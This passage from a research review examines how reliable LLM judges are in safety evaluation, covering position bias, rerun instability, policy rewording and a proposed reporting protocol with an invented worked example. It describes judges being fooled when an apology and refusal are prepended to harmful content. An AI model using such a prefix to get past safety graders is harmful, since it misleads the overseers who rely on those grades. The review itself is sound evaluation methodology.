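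The six judges in that study are open-weight models. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of ten models that are more capable, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models sorted 200 sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Like scoring a response, this requires a model to place a text on an ordered scale, though it isn't judging in the usual sense.

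One version of the prompt used 1 for very negative and 5 for very positive. The other reversed these meanings in both the instructions and the 25 labelled examples. With the temperature at zero, the reversal changed the predicted class for 8.5% to 19.5% of the sentences, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute all of these changes to the reversal because they treat temperature zero as deterministic. Ayyagari's repeated runs make that assumption doubtful. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' second experiment, at a temperature of 0.7, is more informative because they also repeated the unchanged prompt.

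| Model | Classes changed by repeating the prompt | Classes changed by reversing the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 21.0% |

For six of the ten models, the reversal changed significantly more classes than a repeat did. The other four include Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that random variation hid the effect in those four. That is possible with only 200 sentences, but their data don't rule out that the effect is very small.

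Reversing the scale moves the options, but it also makes higher numbers mean worse responses, which may cause errors in a model trained mostly on ratings where 5 is best. The rubric study changed only each number's place in the list, not its meaning, so it gives clearer evidence about the effect of position.

The two studies also differ on whether shorter scales are more stable, but both can be right because they measured different things. Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured how often reversal changed a judge's answer. Going from five classes to three or two cut these changes by 16 to 17 percentage points for the small model Qwen3-8B, and they conclude that simpler scales are easier and more stable. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues measured position preference, which for most judges was weaker with three or five options than with two or nine. With fewer classes, a model has fewer neighbouring classes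 to switch to, so its answer changes less often even if its position preference is just as strong.

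## Which protocol reveals the failures that matter for safety evaluation

In safety work, a judge may compare two models, label pairs of responses for training, or decide whether a particular response is harmful. A judge that changes its verdict on 20% of pairs when the response order is swapped can be good enough for comparing two models but useless for deciding whether a particular response is harmful.

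### Comparing two models

The order-averaged score is usually enough to tell which of two models gives safer answers over thousands of prompts, because only the totals matter. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured how far response order can skew the results without averaging. They had 11 judges pick the safer of two responses, or call a tie, on 2,303 pairs. The prompts covered child sexual abuse material, other sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. They recorded how far one model's win rate moved when the responses swapped places. They also showed the judges two identical responses, and reran unchanged prompts at temperature zero. Positive numbers in the table mean the judge favoured the first position.

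| Judge | Net preference between identical responses | Shift in win rate after a swap | Verdicts changed by a rerun | Win rate change in a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | −11 | −29 | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | −23 | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 18 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | −15 | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | −4 | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Command R | −36 | 0 | 1.6% | 0.6% |

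GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts on a rerun, but win rates moved by only half a point. Showing the responses in a fixed order can do far more harm. With Claude 3 Haiku as the judge, responses in the second slot gained 29 points, which could easily make the less safe of two similar models look safer. Command R's shift of zero may hide many flips in opposite directions, but these do little harm when only the totals matter.

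Showing a judge two identical responses is a poor substitute for swapping the order of two different ones. GPT-4o-mini had almost no net preference for either position when the responses were identical, but a strong one when they differed.

The structure and wording of the grading prompt can also decide a close comparison. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. The 12 grading prompts shared one definition of harm but differed in structure and wording. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts. It was the least safe model under all 12, but whether GLM-5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the prompt. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models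 under different benchmarks and scoring methods, and there too the models in the middle moved most. A close comparison therefore needs several wordings of the grading prompt as well as both response orders.

### Labelling training data

Developers can replace human preference labels with a judge's verdicts, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used Google's PaLM 2 to label pairs of responses for summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness. They asked the model which response was better and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". Then they swapped the responses, asked again and averaged each response's two probabilities to get a "soft" label, such as 60% for response A.

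The reward model learns from this soft label through the loss

−y · log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − y) · log σ(r_B − r_A)

where y is the label for A, r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores, and σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is linear in y, so a label from one randomly chosen order gives the same loss on average as the mean of both orders. A random order therefore adds noise to the labels but doesn't favour either response. As on a benchmark, it can be better to label twice as many pairs once each.

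The noise can be large. When comparing summaries, the largest PaLM 2 labeller chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. If the smallest judged each pair only once, in a random order, those pairs alone would make about 28% of its labels wrong, assuming that every pair has a better response. Lee and colleagues didn't publish these rates for the harmlessness pairs.

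A fixed order does more damage. When the smallest labeller flipped, it chose the second response 99% of the time. If a developer always put a newer model's answers second, this labeller would prefer them on at least 55% of pairs, regardless of content. A pairwise judge trained on these labels could learn to prefer the second response. A reward model that scores each response separately has no order to learn from, so it would learn to reward features that distinguish the newer model's answers, such as their style.

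Collecting more labels doesn't fix this. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an AI labeller's score as the true reward plus a bias δ(x) that depends on the input x, and notes that such a bias doesn't average out with more data. Randomizing the order turns the part of δ caused by a response's position into noise, but leaves the rest, such as a preference for long or confident answers.

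*HRLAIF* (2024), which trains for helpfulness and harmlessness, also compares each pair in both orders and averages the scores. It uses the average only to decide which response ranks higher, so it doesn't preserve which pairs were nearly tied.

Another option is to discard every pair on which the judge flips. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, the four small judges were right in the original order on 47% to 51% of the JudgeBench pairs that flipped, and on 60% to 69% of those that didn't. Discarding the flipped pairs would therefore still leave 31% to 40% of the remaining labels wrong.

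Imperfect labels can still be useful for training. PaLM 2's harmlessness labels matched human preferences on at most 72% of pairs. Yet human raters judged 88% of a model's responses harmless after it was trained on AI labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either kind of training.

### Deciding a single case

When a judge decides whether to block a response, an opposite mistake on another response doesn't make up for getting this one wrong. Safety evaluation therefore depends on how often the judge is right in both orders (C), wrong in both (W) or inconsistent (F) on each kind of case, which a total across all cases can hide. Suppose a judge flips on 50 of 1,000 pairs, a rate of 5%. If all 50 flips are among the 100 pairs about self-harm, its flip rate on those pairs is 50%.

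Safety results often concentrate like this. In Zhang's experiment, changing the prompt moved the harmful-response rate by up to 39.6 points on copyright requests, by at most 5.4 points in any other category, and not at all on harassment. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests but accounted for about four fifths of the movement when each category is weighted by its size. In the *RewardBench* safety results, one model averages 89.7% and scores at least 93% on four of the five subsets, but only 62.5% on the fifth, Do-Not-Answer.

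Totals across questions can also hide net slot preferences. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Yagubyan found that the first response won most runs on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance. But when he tested each question separately, the judge showed a significant preference for one slot on 24 of the 29.

### How often judges flip on safety pairs

Very few results answer this question directly, and no large study seems to have published C, W and both kinds of flip for safety pairs. The available figures mostly give limits on these values.

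Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant report net shifts, which give the minimum share of verdicts that changed. If a win rate moved by 29 points, the verdict changed on at least 29% of pairs, counting changes to or from a tie. They also averaged each judge's agreement with human labels over both orders. Llama 3 70B averaged 78% on pairs about child sexual abuse material and 59% on those about self-harm. It could therefore have agreed with the labels in both orders on 56% to 78% of the first group and on 18% to 59% of the second, a range too wide to be of much use.

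In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran RewardBench twice, once with the better response always in one slot and once with it always in the other. On the Safety section, a 32-billion-parameter chat model scored 77.1% in one arrangement and 81.6% in the other. If the model always gave a valid verdict, these scores mean that swapping the order changed its choice on between 4.5% and 41.3% of pairs.

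*OffsetBias* (2024) tested judges with the responses in both orders on HHH Alignment, whose "harmless" part has only 58 pairs. On that part, GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 96.6% across the two orders, so it was right in both on at least 93% of pairs. GPT-3.5 averaged 86.2%, so its flip rate could be as high as 28%. The paper reports agreement between orders only for the whole set, which also covers helpfulness and honesty.

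Newer judges may be much less sensitive to response order. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five language models released in 2026 on 439 general questions, from code to role play. After accounting for changes that occurred when the same prompt ran twice, the paper reports that swapping the responses hardly affected the verdicts. Eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text, did change their verdicts after a swap.

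These low rates may not hold for safety, because judges flip most on close pairs and safety pairs are often close. Lee and colleagues had people rate the harmlessness of each response separately because many responses were equally safe and hard to rank.

### Graders that read one response

Many safety graders judge one response at a time, so swapping the order of responses can't test them. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, labels each response as safe, unsafe or disputed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of how rewarding misbehaviour changes a model's character, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the harmfulness of each answer. Swapping also can't test reward models that score responses one at a time. *Reward Auditor* (2025) instead altered the safety items in RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, and found that nearly all the reward models it tested were fragile.

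One way to test a pointwise grader is to reword the response. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges grade answers to violent or criminal requests and to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance. They then translated the questions and answers into five other languages. On the advice questions, the judge Command-A's safety verdicts agreed across languages 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. The raw agreement was high because Command-A gave nearly every answer the same verdict. Its agreement across languages about which few answers were exceptions, usually the ones that matter most in safety work, was close to chance.

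They also had a model paraphrase the advice answers in ten ways, but some paraphrases made the endorsement stronger or weaker, so a change of verdict on those could be correct.

The closest equivalent of a swap test is to keep the response and reword the policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, did this for judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions along with a written safety policy, and call the behaviour safe or unsafe. They made three kinds of rewrite that should leave every verdict unchanged:

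- changing the syntax, for example from active to passive
- replacing words with others of the same force, such as "must not" with "is prohibited from"
- moving exceptions from the individual clauses to a section at the front

Weng and colleagues required three annotators to agree that a rewrite preserved six aspects of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and the level of risk it tolerates. They also ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which identical runs disagreed. They then replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. This guards against a judge that passes the rewrite test by ignoring the policy.

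| Judge | Identical runs disagree | Extra flips, all equivalent rewrites | Extra flips, moved exceptions | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

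Almost every flip in the last column went from unsafe to safe, as it should. The judges respond to the policy, but all except GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4-mini also responded clearly to rewrites that changed nothing of substance. Gemini 3 Flash often returned output that the software couldn't read, and counting those failures as flips would raise its flip rate from 7.6% to 26.6%.

In Weng and colleagues' table, a real policy change altered between 32% and 71% of judges' verdicts, while equivalent rewrites altered fewer than 10%. These results don't support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningless rewrites and real policy changes "with comparable strength". The effect of the rewrites is still a problem for anyone who treats each verdict as the truth.

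They also report that 18% to 43% of flips were "unreasonable", meaning they occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. For GPT-5.6 Sol the share was 31%, although this judge had no extra flips. About half of the relevant cases were clear and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so roughly 30% of flips would fall in that group if they were scattered at random. The 31% is therefore good evidence that the judge is also unstable on clear cases, but not that the wording caused the flips.

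The judges mostly flipped on different items. In every pair of judges, both flipped on less than 20% of the items where at least one did, and in two pairs on less than 5%. If two judges each flipped on a random 10% of items, the overlap would be about 5%. A second judge from another company might catch many of these failures, but if flips were random, reruns of the same judge would also overlap very little.

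A judge's result under one policy may not hold under another. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest extra flips under the first policy and the most under a second, so a team needs to run the test on the policy it uses.

The totals changed much more in Zhang's experiment, by up to 20 points between prompts that differed only in surface wording. One wording was consistently stricter, so the changes added up instead of cancelling out. But nobody certified that his prompts were equivalent, and he didn't repeat any of them unchanged.

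The order of the answer options is also worth testing. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that some models changed their classification of every ambiguous item when the prompt template or the order of the categories changed. This result comes from a blog post and combines both kinds of change, so it is a reason to test option order but not an estimate of its effect.

### A reporting protocol

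A benchmark for safety judges could reveal most of these problems by doing the following:

1. Run every pair in both orders, and rerun a random sample unchanged in each order.
2. Report C, W, first-slot flips and second-slot flips separately.
3. List ties in both orders, ties in only one order, and invalid outputs.
4. Give all these counts for each category of harm, with the number of pairs.
5. State what guessing would score under the same rule and with the same tie option.
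6. Repeat part of the test with equivalent wordings of the policy, and with one policy that should change the verdicts.
7. Release the raw verdicts with the exact prompts and model versions.

Ties should be reported separately because a summary can count them as successes. Zarei and colleagues reasonably count a tie in both orders as consistent, but a judge that always called ties would then be 100% consistent. Invalid outputs are a particular concern in safety work. Malik and colleagues note that providers' safety filters may have blocked some of the safety requests in RewardBench 2, and in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the harm judge's provider blocked some of the answers the judge was supposed to grade. The blocked items are unlikely to be a random sample.

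For a pointwise grader, the same categories apply to wordings instead of orders. C is the share of responses it grades correctly under every equivalent wording, W is the share it grades wrongly under all of them, and F is the share on which its verdict changes. A benchmark should split W into harmful responses graded as safe and safe responses graded as harmful, because the two mistakes have very different consequences.

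### The protocol on 200 pairs

Here are the results of an invented judge on 200 pairs, each with a safer response that experts have identified.

| Outcome | Violent crime | Fraud | Self-harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders (C) | 90 | 62 | 6 | 158 |
| Wrong in both orders (W) | 5 | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| First-slot flip | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Second-slot flip | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tie in one order | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
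| Tie in both orders | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Invalid output | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pairs | 100 | 80 | 20 | 200 |

The judge does much worse on self-harm than its totals suggest. Across all pairs, it is right in both orders on 79% and flips on only 6%. On self-harm pairs, it flips on 45% and is right in both orders on 30%, not far above the 25% it would get by tossing a coin for each verdict. When it picks the same response twice on self-harm, it is right six times out of eight, but a coin would do at least that well about one time in seven.

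Twenty pairs are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for that 45% flip rate runs from about 26% to 66%, and the interval for the 10% of consistent errors runs from about 3% to 30%. If self-harm cases matter, the benchmark needs more of them, even if that means fewer pairs from categories where the judge is nearly always right.

Suppose we rerun the judge once on each self-harm pair in each order, and 4 of the 40 reruns change the verdict. The repeat instability is then 10%, so about 35 of the 45 points come from the order.

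Running all 200 pairs in both orders takes 400 calls. Rerunning 50 of them in each order, including all the self-harm pairs, adds 100. Testing three equivalent policy wordings on the same 50 pairs in both orders adds 300. The total is 800 calls, four times as many as showing each pair once. Applying every step to all the pairs would take 2,000 calls. Each policy that should change the verdicts adds another 100 calls on the sample of 50. For a pointwise grader, Weng and colleagues' main design uses eight calls per item, or 3,200 for the 400 responses in this set.

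A team that then uses the judge on similar pairs could send every flip, tie and invalid output to a person, which would be 24 pairs in 200. Of the remaining 176 verdicts, 18 would be wrong, including 11 on fraud, and the team couldn't tell them from the correct ones by the judge's behaviour.

### Errors that no swap or rewording reveals

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant deliberately created errors of this kind by putting an apology and a refusal in front of a response and leaving the rest unchanged. Judges then compared the altered response with the original in both orders. A response that says it can't help and then writes ten tweets promoting a conspiracy theory is no safer than the tweets alone, yet GPT-4 Turbo preferred the versions with an apology by a net 97 points, and GPT-4o by 83. A judge with a preference that strong picks the same response in both orders on nearly every pair. Rewording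 the policy might not help either if the judge treats an apology as a sign of safety.

Averaging over both orders doesn't protect a comparison of two models from a judge's bias towards apologies. Adding apologies to one model's answers raised its win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A jury of three judges, chosen partly because their biases pointed in opposite directions, was more resistant but still favoured apologies.

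Agreement between graders is only weak evidence that their grades are correct, because graders can make the same mistakes. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, a judge from another model family regraded 300 answers and agreed closely with the first judge (kappa = 0.88), but two models can both mistake an apology for a refusal. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) graded each response with three equivalent prompts and acknowledges that they "may still share systematic errors".

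Repetition can even make a wrong verdict look reliable. In one of Weng and colleagues' cases, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but the judge labelled its behaviour unsafe in all three identical runs. The verdict changed to safe only when an irrelevant exception was moved to the front of the policy. If the judge had been slightly more stable, it would have given the wrong verdict in every run and for every wording, and only a person who read the case could have found the mistake.
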